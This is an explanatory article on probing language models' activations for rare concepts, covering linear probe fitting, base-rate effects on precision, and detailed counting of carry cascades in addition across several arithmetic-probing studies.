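# Probing Neural Networks for Rare Concepts: Scarce Examples and the Limits of Linear Decoding

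## What does a probe measure, and in what senses can a concept be rare?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries information about a particular concept. The method takes little compute and works well for concepts with plenty of examples. It becomes unreliable for concepts that seldom occur, such as deception by a language model that is almost always honest, or a carry that passes through several columns in an addition problem.

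A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, every layer produces a vector of numbers called the activation, which the next layer takes as input. The vector's length d is the width of the layer, several thousand in a large model. Training adjusts the network to improve its outputs, but nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the activations represent.

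To probe for a concept, a researcher collects inputs with the concept (positives) and without it (negatives), records the network's activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart, leaving the network unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations.

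### The linear probe and two ways to fit it

A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in the activation, and a single number b, the bias. For an activation x, it multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b to get the score w · x + b. If the score is above some threshold, usually zero, the probe classifies the concept as present. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the threshold defines a flat boundary perpendicular to it.

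The classifier is kept simple because a more flexible one might compute the concept from other information in the activation, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the network. Belinkov (2021) reviews the dispute over this reasoning in *Probing Classifiers*, including the opposite argument that only the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activation contains.

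Logistic regression is the more common way to fit w and b. It converts the score s into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and finds the w and b that minimise the sum of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses such a penalty and rescales the activations to zero mean and unit variance.

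The difference of class means, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is the average activation of the positives minus the average activation of the negatives, so finding it requires no search. The bias can then place the boundary halfway between the two averages.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the directions for truth and an unrelated concept are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts w away from the unrelated concept because this separates the training examples by a wider margin, so w classifies well but is a poor estimate of the truth direction. The difference of means stays on the truth direction, provided the unrelated concept varies independently of truth. However, it separates the classes less well when the line between their averages is not the best direction for separating them,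 which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives as a reason to favour logistic regression. To classify new data from the training distribution, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which deliberately reintroduces a tilt.

### From labelled sentences to a test score

In one of their datasets, Marks and Tegmark label statements of the form "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. They take the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement, because their earlier experiments suggested that the network gathers information about the whole statement there. When no position stands out, researchers pool activations from several. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried the mean over all tokens, the maximum,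 the last token and a weighted sum.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Two true statements (Tokyo in Japan, Toronto in Canada) have the invented activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), with mean (4, 2). Two false ones (Hanoi in Poland, Chicago in Canada) have the invented activations (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). The difference of means is w = (3, 1). The midpoint between the means is (2.5, 1.5), where w · x = 9, so b = −9. We can now test this probe on six new statements.

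| Statement | Label | Activation | Score | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 1) | 4 | yes |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (2, 2) | −1 | no |
| Oslo is in Kenya | false | (3, 1) | 1 | yes |
| Rome is in Ghana | false | (2, 0) | −3 | no |
| Cairo is in Chile | false | (1, 1) | −5 | no |
| Delhi is in Spain | false | (0, 2) | −7 | no |

Recall is the share of positives that score above the threshold, here 1 of 2. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that score above it, 1 of 4. Precision is the share of examples above the threshold that are positive, 1 of 2. All three depend on the threshold. Lowering it to −2 raises recall to 1 and precision to 2/3, while the false-positive rate stays at 1/4.

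AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half, as in the formula in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026). The positive scores higher in seven of the table's eight such pairs (Lima scores lower than Oslo), so the AUC is 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. With so few examples, each metric can take only a few values. Reversing the order of one pair changes the AUC by 1/8, and recall can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 because there are two positives.

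Plain accuracy, 4 of 6 here, is the usual score when a dataset has equal numbers of positives and negatives. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) describes such balanced datasets as the usual arrangement. Accuracy is nearly worthless for a concept present in one example out of a thousand, since a classifier that always outputs "absent" reaches 99.9%.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of examples in which the concept is present. Recall and the false-positive rate do not, because recall is computed only from positives and the false-positive rate only from negatives. If π is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F). A probe with R = 0.9 and F = 0.01 has a precision of 99% on a balanced test set. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the same probe has a precision of about 8%, so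 about eleven in twelve of its alarms are false. Tyagi and Heimersheim report AUC and the recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, both on balanced test sets. These metrics are a fair way to compare probes, but working out how many alarms would be genuine also requires the real base rate.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) encountered a related problem in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They looked for neurons (single coordinates of an activation) that respond to the titles of scientific papers and found one with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.95. But when they counted the neuron's activations, titles made up less than half. The rest were section headings, which are so scarce among randomly sampled non-title tokens that they had barely affected the F1 score.

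### Concepts as directions

Probing with a single direction makes most sense if the network itself stores concepts as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis as x ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m, where x is an activation, each v is the direction of one concept, and each c is that concept's value on the given input.

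A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storage of more than d concepts along directions that overlap. A concept with value cᵢ and direction vᵢ adds cᵢ(w · vᵢ) to the output of a probe with weights w, so other active concepts can interfere with the reading of the one being probed. If w · vⱼ is 0.3 and concept j has the value 2, the output rises by 0.6 even if the probed concept is absent. A linear representation therefore does not guarantee linear accessibility, the ability to recover each concept's value with one fixed linear probe.

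A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions without labels. It is a second, small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of coefficients, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and limits the number or size of the nonzero coefficients. Researchers choose a probe's concept beforehand, but they have to interpret an SAE's directions after training, and those directions need not be the ones the original network uses.

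### Three senses of "rare"

Researchers who call a concept rare or sparse may mean that a dataset contains few positive examples of it, that few concepts are active in any one activation, or that the concept seldom occurs in the network's training text. These three kinds of scarcity have different remedies.

Scarcity in the probing data depends on which examples the researcher has collected. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam with as few as one to ten spam emails against 1,750 legitimate ones. Spam is hardly an obscure concept for a modern language model, and they call it relatively simple. They limited the spam examples to imitate a future in which only a few verified cases of misbehaviour exist.

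A code is sparse when only k of m possible concepts are active on any one input, with k much smaller than m. If m is 10,000 and k is 20, the average concept has a base rate of 0.2%. Language readily produces such codes because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, exactly one of all possible two-token sequences can end at a given position. "Social security" is therefore absent at almost every position, but a researcher can gather thousands of examples by searching a large corpus for the phrase. Base rates also vary widely around the average. For example, "this text is in French" holds at every token of a French document.

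Rarity in the network's own training data determines whether the network has a representation for a probe to find. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the subject and object of a fact appeared together during training, and found a strong link between the average count for a relation and the model's tendency to represent that relation linearly. More probing data cannot make up for this kind of rarity. A researcher can fill a template with a thousand statements about an obscure relation, half of them true, and have a large, balanced dataset for a relation that rarely appeared in the network's training data.

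The three senses of rarity tend to coincide when the probing data are a random sample of the training text, but they can still differ because of sample size. A concept with a base rate of 0.1% occurs a million times in a billion training tokens and about once in a probing sample of a thousand. Addition is another example. Of the hundred pairs of digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so a network trained on random sums gets a carry out of the units column in 45% of them. For that carry to pass through the next two columns, the digits in each must sum to nine, so this happens in only 0.45% of sums. The training data may include many thousands of these sums, while a modest random test set contains a handful.

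Gurnee and colleagues use "sparse probe" for a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights, which therefore reads at most k neurons. This k is different from the k of a sparse code, which is the number of active concepts. Limiting the number of neurons helps locate a concept within a layer, and the limit does not depend on how common the concept is. They applied sparse probes to more than a hundred concepts in seven language models. A single neuron was enough to detect French text. The sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they had observed, although each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases.

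### Decodable and used

A good test score is evidence that a classifier of the chosen type can decode the concept from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. Belinkov attributes this gap to the procedure itself, because the probe is trained after the network, on frozen activations, and without reference to the network's original task. Probes can even decode a concept from an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

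Testing whether a network uses the information a probe decodes requires intervening on the network's activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues proposed removing that information from the activation and checking whether the network's task performance drops more than it does after removing an equal amount of random information. They found that high probing performance did not imply that the network used the information.

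*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar result in small networks that predict closing brackets. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the nesting directions did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Further interventions showed that the nesting directions do help compute where attention goes, so whether they count as used depends on where one intervenes.

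Sometimes the direction a probe finds does affect the model's output. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along their truth directions and got language models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions computed from the difference of means had the larger effect. Activations can also affect the output when a probe decodes little from them. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that some middle-layer activations influenced the predicted count although probes could decode the count from them only weakly. It also reports that probes could decode the count from some final-layer activations that had no influence on the prediction.

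## How do joint conditions on tokens use up the available examples?

A fair test of a probe needs positive examples and negative examples that differ from them only in the concept. Both become hard to find when the concept is a joint condition, which holds only if several tokens or digits each meet their own condition. Addition is a convenient example because the exact number of cases is easy to calculate.

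### Counting carries

When two numbers with independent, uniformly random digits are added, each column holds one of 100 digit pairs (a, b), with a from the upper number and b from the lower. A column produces a carry by itself if a + b is at least 10. For a given a, this is true for a different values of b, from 10 − a to 9, so the total is 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45, the 45 pairs mentioned earlier. Another 10 pairs sum to nine, one for each value of a, and the remaining 45 sum to eight or less.

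A column whose digits sum to nine passes on a carry that arrives from the right, since 9 + 1 = 10, but produces none on its own. A column that sums to eight or less absorbs the carry. Moj (2026), in *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations*, sorts digit pairs into those that generate a carry, those that propagate one and those that kill one.

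Because the columns are independent, the probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next j columns is 0.45 × 0.1^j. In 3627 + 6375 = 10002, for example, the units column produces a carry (7 + 5 = 12), and the carry passes through the other three columns because the digits in each sum to nine.

| Further columns passed (j) | Probability | Average number in 10,000 problems | Problems for an average of 100 positives |
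|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 4,500 | 222 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 450 | 2,222 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 45 | 22,222 |
| 3 | 0.00045 | 4.5 | 222,222 |
| 4 | 0.000045 | 0.45 | 2,222,222 |

Ten thousand examples is a realistic size for a probing dataset. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used that many random problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. If each problem had two numbers instead, a dataset of this size would contain 4.5 positives on average at j = 3, and about one in sixteen such datasets would contain one or none. A dataset of 222,000 problems would reach 100 positives only about half the time, and a researcher would need roughly 260,000 to reach 100 with 95% probability.

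Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. *On adding a list of numbers (and other one-dependent determinantal processes)* (Borodin, Diaconis and Fulman, 2009) analyses the carries that occur when a long list of random digits is added up, with a carry each time the running total reaches or passes a multiple of ten. Each addition produces a carry with probability 0.45, but two carries in a row have probability 0.12 instead of 0.45² ≈ 0.20. After a carry, the total tends to end in a small digit, which makes another carry less likely. Words in ordinary text also depend on one another, so multiplying their probabilities may give a figure that is far too high or far too low for a joint condition.

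### Common carries, rare cascades

Carries are common, although a carry that travels through many columns is rare. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) explains that successive carries form a Markov chain, so the chance of the next carry depends only on the present one. When two decimal numbers are added, a column sends out a carry with probability 0.55 if it receives one and 0.45 if it does not. Far enough to the left, the share x of columns that receive a carry therefore satisfies x = 0.45 + 0.1x, so x is one half.

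A random dataset is thus almost perfectly balanced for the concept "this column receives a carry". But 90% of those carries started in the neighbouring column, and only about one in 1,100 passed through exactly three columns on the way. Predicting a carry whenever the neighbouring column's digits sum to ten or more is right 95% of the time. This rule fails only when the neighbour's digits sum to nine and the neighbour receives a carry. A probe could therefore score 95% on this dataset without reading any information about cascades, and counting the positives would not reveal the shortage of cascades.

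The share of digit pairs that sum to nine is easy to get wrong. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) estimates how often a language model would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right if it looked only one column ahead and guessed whenever that column summed to nine. The paper treats the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, which gives an accuracy of 97.4%. But ten digit pairs sum to nine, while only one sums to zero. With uniformly random digits, the model would have to guess in 10% of problems instead of 5.3%, and its accuracy would be 95%.

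Longer numbers give a cascade more places to start. Moj derives a recurrence for the number of digit-pair sequences of length L in which no carry passes through any column. For decimal addition it is N(L) = 100 N(L − 1) − 450 N(L − 2), with N(0) = 1 and N(1) = 100, where 450 is the number of ways to follow one of the 45 generating pairs with one of the 10 propagating pairs. By this recurrence, about 35% of ten-digit sums contain a carry that passes through at least one column. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, put the frequency of the deepest class of cascades in ten-digit problems at about 3 × 10⁻⁴. That figure fits the probability of a cascade through at least four columns, starting anywhere, which is about 6 × 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. A cascade through every column would be far rarer, with a probability below one in a billion.

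A researcher can use these extra cases only if one probe covers all the columns. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, fits a separate probe for each column, so a cascade that ends in the thousands adds no positive example for the hundreds probe. Longer sums also have more carry patterns. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) divides three-digit sums into five classes by their pattern of carries, and four-digit sums into thirteen. Testing each pattern means dividing the sample among them.

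### When the domain runs out

More sampling helps only while there are new problems to sample. Two-digit addition has 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered problems, including numbers with a leading zero. In 45 × 10 = 450 of them, the units column carries into a tens column that sums to nine, so the carry continues into the hundreds. A researcher who draws a million random problems will see these same 450 repeatedly. Only 225 are different if order is ignored, since 37 + 65 and 65 + 37, for example, add the same two numbers.

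The usable sample, which is what remains after the filtering and matching that a fair test requires, is smaller still. Holding the tens-digit tokens constant at 4 and 5 leaves 45 of the 450 positives. Excluding leading zeros instead leaves 360. To also rule out success through memorised operands, the researcher might reserve a random fifth of the ninety remaining numbers for testing. About 230 positives would then have both operands in the training group and 14 would have both in the test group. The other 116 would have one operand in each group and must be discarded. If the model answers three quarters of the test problems correctly and the researcher keeps only those, about ten test positives remain.

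Filters of this kind remove more examples from some groups than from others. Dalton generated 64 training and 64 test problems at each of three lengths (two, four and six digits) and asked versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to solve them step by step. For the final version, discarding answers that did not finish within the token limit cut the training set from 192 problems to 125 and the test set from 192 to 116. The filter kept every two-digit problem, but only 17 of the 64 six-digit training problems and 16 of the 64 six-digit test problems. Six-digit problems can contain the longest cascades, and only they have the two highest columns, so the probes for those columns had 17 training examples each.

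Requirements on pairs of examples rule out more examples, because both members have to qualify. For another experiment, Dalton matched 128 pairs of problems with opposite incoming carries. Only 15 pairs had two complete written solutions, each with an unambiguous starting point for the column in question.

Requiring a particular outcome from the model can be just as restrictive. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) balanced 800 three-digit additions both by output digit and by whether the model had answered correctly. Half of the dataset therefore had to be additions the model got wrong, which can be found only by running the model.

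A small domain also makes it hard to find problems that are not in the model's training data. Dalton searched Olmo's public post-training data for a set of evaluation equations and found 76 of the 98 two-digit equations, one of the 98 four-digit equations, and none of the six-digit ones. Longer numbers relieve this shortage, since five-digit addition alone has ten billion problems, but they also give the model more chances to fail or leave its answer unfinished.

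### Digits that give the carry away

Even with many positive examples, a test may be unfair, because the tokens that define a concept also occur without it, usually in unequal proportions. In the units column of an addition, for example, an upper digit of 9 produces a carry with nine of the ten possible lower digits, but an upper digit of 1 does so with only one. Answering "carry" whenever the upper digit is 6 or more, and "no carry" otherwise, is right for 75 of the 100 digit pairs even though it ignores the lower digit, compared with 55 for always answering "no carry".

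A probe can use this shortcut in language models. Sun and colleagues recovered each digit of the operands from the fifth layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 88% to 100% accuracy, although their probe was a small neural network, not a linear one.

The usual remedy is matching, which means choosing positives and negatives so that a given token is equally frequent in both groups. To match on the upper digit, the researcher keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives for each of its values:

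| Upper digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower digits that give a carry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Lower digits that give none | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Positives kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

This keeps 25 of the 45 positive pairs and 25 of the 55 negative pairs. The upper digit alone now predicts the carry no better than chance.

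Unfortunately, matching makes the lower digit a better predictor of a carry. For any fixed upper digit, only the pairs with larger lower digits carry. With an upper digit of 3, for instance, lower digits 7 to 9 give a carry and 0 to 6 do not. If the researcher discards the surplus pairs at random, the best guess from the lower digit alone is right about 89% of the time in the matched set, up from 75% in the original set.

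Positives and negatives can't be matched on both digits at once, however large the dataset. If each digit had the same distribution in both groups, its average would also be the same in both, and so would the average of a + b. But every positive pair sums to at least 10 and every negative pair to at most 9, so the average sums must differ.

The researcher can minimize the gap by comparing pairs that sum to exactly ten with pairs that sum to exactly nine. For each upper digit from 1 to 9, there is one pair of each kind, such as (3, 7) and (3, 6). Reading only the upper digit then gives 50% accuracy, and reading only the lower digit gives 56%. However, this comparison keeps only 9 of the 45 positives and no longer tests the many carries from larger sums.

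Even this comparison leaves a shortcut for a linear probe. Suppose an activation is just the sum of one vector for the upper digit a and another for the lower digit b, u_a + v_b. The probe's score is then w · u_a + w · v_b plus the bias, which is additive: a number that depends on a plus a number that depends on b. The sum a + b also has this form, and a threshold of 9.5 on it separates carries from non-carries perfectly. If the network stores each digit's size along some direction, a linear probe can therefore find the carry in activations that encode only the two digits, before the network has added them.

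### Why a column that sums to nine is easier to test

"This column sums to nine" is true of only 10 of the 100 digit pairs, but it has none of these problems. Each digit, upper or lower, has exactly one partner that brings the sum to nine, so the chance of a positive is 10% given any value of one digit. The full set of 100 pairs is therefore already matched on both digits, and the researcher doesn't have to discard any.

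Matched examples can be as few as four. The positives (4, 5) and (5, 4) contain the same digits in the same positions as the negatives (4, 4) and (5, 5), only in different combinations. Suppose that an additive score f(a) + g(b) were above a threshold t for both positives and at or below it for both negatives. Adding up the two positive scores gives

f(4) + g(5) + f(5) + g(4) > 2t,

while adding up the two negative scores gives

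f(4) + g(4) + f(5) + g(5) ≤ 2t.

The left-hand sides are equal, so no such score exists. This argument holds for every f and g, including ones that assign an unrelated number to each digit.

The difference of class means fails more obviously. In the full set of 100 pairs, each digit is equally frequent among positives and negatives in each position. So if activations have the form u_a + v_b, the difference between the class means is the zero vector.

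A linear probe that separates the four pairs must therefore use some part of the activation that depends on the two digits jointly. This is evidence that the network has combined them, although it need not have a feature reserved for nine. It might, for example, represent each possible column sum along its own direction. The carry has four and a half times as many positives, but it is harder to test fairly because a linear probe can compute it from the separate digits.

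A cascade requires a carry from the units and a tens column that sums to nine, and a researcher can test the second condition more cleanly than the first. Adding 45 or 55 to 47 or 57 gives four problems, all with a carry from the units. The tens digits sum to nine in 47 + 55 and 57 + 45, so the carry passes through, but they don't in 47 + 45 or 57 + 55. The same four operands appear in both pairs, so the comparison works even for a model that treats each two-digit number as a single token. To test the units condition, the researcher has to keep the tens at nine and compare units that carry with units that do not, which brings back the mismatch in digits.

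### What enrichment changes

In a large domain, a researcher can construct rare cases instead of sampling at random. Of the ten billion five-digit problems, 4.5 million carry from the units through the next three columns. A researcher can produce as many of these positives as a probe could need by choosing one of the 45 generating pairs for the units, one of the 10 propagating pairs for each of the next three columns, and any pair for the last. Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 three-digit problems in a similar way. One set contains problems where a carry passes from the units through the tens, another contains problems where the units carry stops at the tens, and a third contains problems whose tens digits sum to nine but receive no carry.

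Enrichment raises the base rate, which raises the precision. The probe described earlier has a precision of 99% on a balanced dataset, but its precision would be only about 4% for a cascade with a natural base rate of 0.00045.

Adding only positives also creates a new shortcut. Suppose half of the dataset consists of constructed cascades with j = 3 and the other half of random problems without one. In every positive, the same three columns each sum to nine, which happens in only about 0.055% of the negatives. A classifier that checked only those three columns would score 99.97%, even though it could not tell whether the units produced a carry to pass along. To expose this shortcut, the researcher must also construct near misses, in which the three columns each sum to nine but the units do not carry.

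Including many near misses in a test set distorts the false-positive rate. If a probe wrongly fires on 20% of near misses and 0.1% of other negatives, its false-positive rate is about 10% on a test set with equal numbers of each. On random problems, where near misses are scarce, the rate would be about 0.11%. Reporting the rate for each group separately shows how the probe performs on the harder cases, and weighting those rates by the groups' natural frequencies gives a realistic estimate for ordinary data.

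Altering existing problems changes the mix of tokens less visibly. To help small networks learn cascades, Quirke and colleagues enriched 60% of their training data with difficult cases. For addition, they changed a random subset of one operand's digits so that those columns summed to nine. Consider a probing dataset that applies this recipe to 60% of its problems and alters each column with probability one half. Cascades with j = 3 become about fifty times as frequent, rising from 0.045% to 2.3%. Each digit remains as common as before, because 9 − b is uniformly random whenever b is. But the share of columns that generate a carry falls from 45% to 31.5%, and the columns are no longer independent. Nearly all the cascades now come from altered problems, which have extra columns that sum to nine. In random problems, a column outside the cascade would sum to nine in 10% of both positives and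 negatives. Here it does so in 55% of the positives and 37% of the negatives, so a probe can improve its score by reading that irrelevant column.

Constructed cases may also be unrepresentative of the concept. Dalton's evaluation problems included some in which a carry passes through every column, and some "distractors" whose digits suggest carries but don't form a long chain. All three versions of the model did best on the long chains (97% to 100% correct) and worst on the distractors (66% to 74%). Dalton notes that some of the constructed long chains were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains. The only four-digit equation found in the post-training data was 9999 + 1 = 10000, a stock example of a carry through every column.

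## What have probes found of the intermediate quantities in arithmetic?

Researchers have trained probes to decode answer digits, column sums and carries from language models, with accuracies from no better than guessing to almost 99%. Three studies did this for addition, and each balanced its data differently.

| Study | Model | Additions | Balanced by | Probed quantity | Accuracy of logistic probe |
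|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 800 with three-digit numbers | answer digit and correctness of the model's answer | hundreds digit of the sum | over 90% in the last layers |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 10,000 with three ten-digit numbers | carry into the probed column | that carry | 97% |
| Dalton | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 192 for training and 192 for testing, with two, four or six digits | number of carries | carry out of a column | 72% to 73% at the end of the prompt |

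None of the three reports how its probes did on long cascades, and a high overall accuracy can hide failures there.

### One linear score or ten

Sun and colleagues recorded activations at the equals sign, just before Gemma 2 2B gives its answer. They probed for the hundreds digit because it was wrong in 3,328 of the 3,329 mistakes the model made on about 320,000 additions. They trained each probe on 560 of their 800 problems and tested it on the other 240.

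The probe they call "linear" is a regression that computes a single number, w · x + b, and rounds it to the nearest integer. Its accuracy was low at every layer. Their logistic probe has a separate weight vector for each of the ten digits and chooses the digit with the highest score. In the last four or five layers, it predicted the digit the model was about to give with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. A small neural network used as a probe did about as well.

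The regression found no single direction along which the digits lie in order, at equal steps. This doesn't show that linear probes fail on this digit, because the logistic probe is also a linear classifier. Each of its ten scores is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.

One reason could be that the digits lie on a circle. When Sun and colleagues plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variance, a circular layout appeared in the later layers. They built a circular probe to match it, which projects the activation onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit:

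θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x), ŷ = 10θ / 2π

The atan2 function gives the angle, between 0 and 2π, of the point with horizontal coordinate w₂ · x and vertical coordinate w₁ · x. For example, an angle of 108 degrees corresponds to 3. This probe has only two weight vectors but did as well as the logistic one.

Projecting a circle onto a single direction maps two points to almost every value. If digit k lies at 36k degrees on the circle, the best-fitting linear regression predicts 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 7.1 for both 6 and 8. Rounding its predictions gives the wrong answer for at least eight of the ten digits. But a straight line can separate any one of the ten points from the other nine, so ten linear scores can identify all of them.

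The circle probably doesn't fully explain why the regression failed. The first digits of the sums in this dataset run from 2 to 9, which leaves a gap in the circle. The best regression on those eight points would still get four of them right, but the actual regression recovered almost nothing. The circle also may not occur in every model. Wen and colleagues found that the last layer of other models arranges the digits in a sequence, with 0 and 9 far apart.

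Sun and colleagues argue that the successful probes did not add the numbers themselves, because the operands' digits were already decodable at layer 5, whereas the sum's hundreds digit became decodable only much later. They conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. The failed regression is also evidence that the probes did not do the addition. If the activations had stored the size of both operands accurately along some direction, the regression could have computed (a + b)/100 − 0.495, which always rounds to the right digit.

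Balancing the examples by answer digit does not control how often each pattern of carries occurs. In about 4% of three-digit additions with a sum below 1,000, a carry passes from the units through the tens into the hundreds. A random sample of 800 would contain about 31 of these, with about nine in the test set. The additions the model got wrong may include more of them.

The balance also affects how useful the probes are for catching errors. Sun and colleagues built error detectors from the probes, and most of them predicted whether the model's answer was correct with over 90% accuracy on data where half of the answers were wrong. The model's actual error rate was about 1%. At that rate, a detector that is right about 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would raise ten or eleven false alarms for every error it caught.

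### Probes matched to a wave pattern

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) extended the periodic approach from single digits to whole numbers. They studied Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, which have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999. Each token has one embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input, so there is only one example per number, and an ordinary logistic probe can't learn a weight vector for a number outside its training set.

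Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by tying the weight vectors together. It gives each integer i the score

score(i) = (A sᵢ) · (C x),

where x is the embedding and sᵢ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of i at different frequencies. The learned matrices A and C map the list and the embedding into a shared space of 100 dimensions, and the integer with the highest score wins. A wave with a period of ten, for example, has the same value at 42 and 52, but a slower wave can tell them apart. For any given i, the score is still a weighted sum of the numbers in x, so this is a linear classifier too. Because the waves fix how the weights change from one integer to the next, the probe can recognise numbers it has never seen.

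Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probe on numbers left out of training. Its accuracy was close to perfect for most models, and it did better than regressions on the number's value or its logarithm and a similar probe built on binary digits. In Llama 3 1B, it decoded only four of the thousand embeddings incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999). Its accuracy fell to zero when they shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors. When they adjusted the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

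The exception was OLMo 2 32B, on which the sinusoidal probe did poorly even though the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. The probe failed because the model's embeddings show little of the wave pattern it assumes. More examples can make a probe's weights more accurate, but they don't help when the probe has the wrong form for the data, as when a regression is fitted to a circle or a sinusoidal probe to embeddings without waves.

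These embeddings represent the operands before the network has computed anything. A periodic code for the operands doesn't guarantee one for the carries, which take only two values when the network adds two numbers.

### Carries

Wen and colleagues probed the last layer of Qwen3-4B at the point where it was about to produce the fifth digit of the sum. With three numbers to add, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2, and they chose problems so that all three were equally common at this column. They fitted a logistic probe for each of several quantities, on data balanced for that quantity:

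| Quantity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model produced | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column's own sum, without the carry | 98.60% |
| Carry into the column | 96.84% |
| Correct answer digit | 94.85% |
| Whether the model's digit was correct | 82.41% |

The probe's 96.84% accuracy on the carry is weak evidence that the activations track carries over several columns. A probe that used only the sum of the three digits in the next column to the right, and always predicted the likelier carry, would be right about 96% of the time on data balanced in this way. It would be wrong only when those digits sum to 8, 9, 18 or 19 and an unusual carry arrives from further right.

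Wen and colleagues describe the influence of all the columns to the right with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

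When a carry passes through a long run of columns, the carry potential Φ is just above an integer. In a sum of two numbers, Φ is between 1 and 1.001 after a carry has passed through three columns. If the three columns each sum to nine but no carry reaches them, Φ is between 0.999 and 1. Qwen3-4B made most of its off-by-one errors in these cases. Wen and colleagues fitted its error rate with a model in which the network estimates Φ with normally distributed noise and then rounds down. In the best fit, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05, and R² was 0.80. At that noise level, the network would get the carry wrong about half the time when Φ is at an integer and about one time in six when Φ is 0.05 away. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for five.

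Balancing a dataset by carry value doesn't balance it by the distance from Φ to the nearest integer. If the digits are otherwise random, only about one problem in forty has a Φ within 0.01 of the boundary between two carries.

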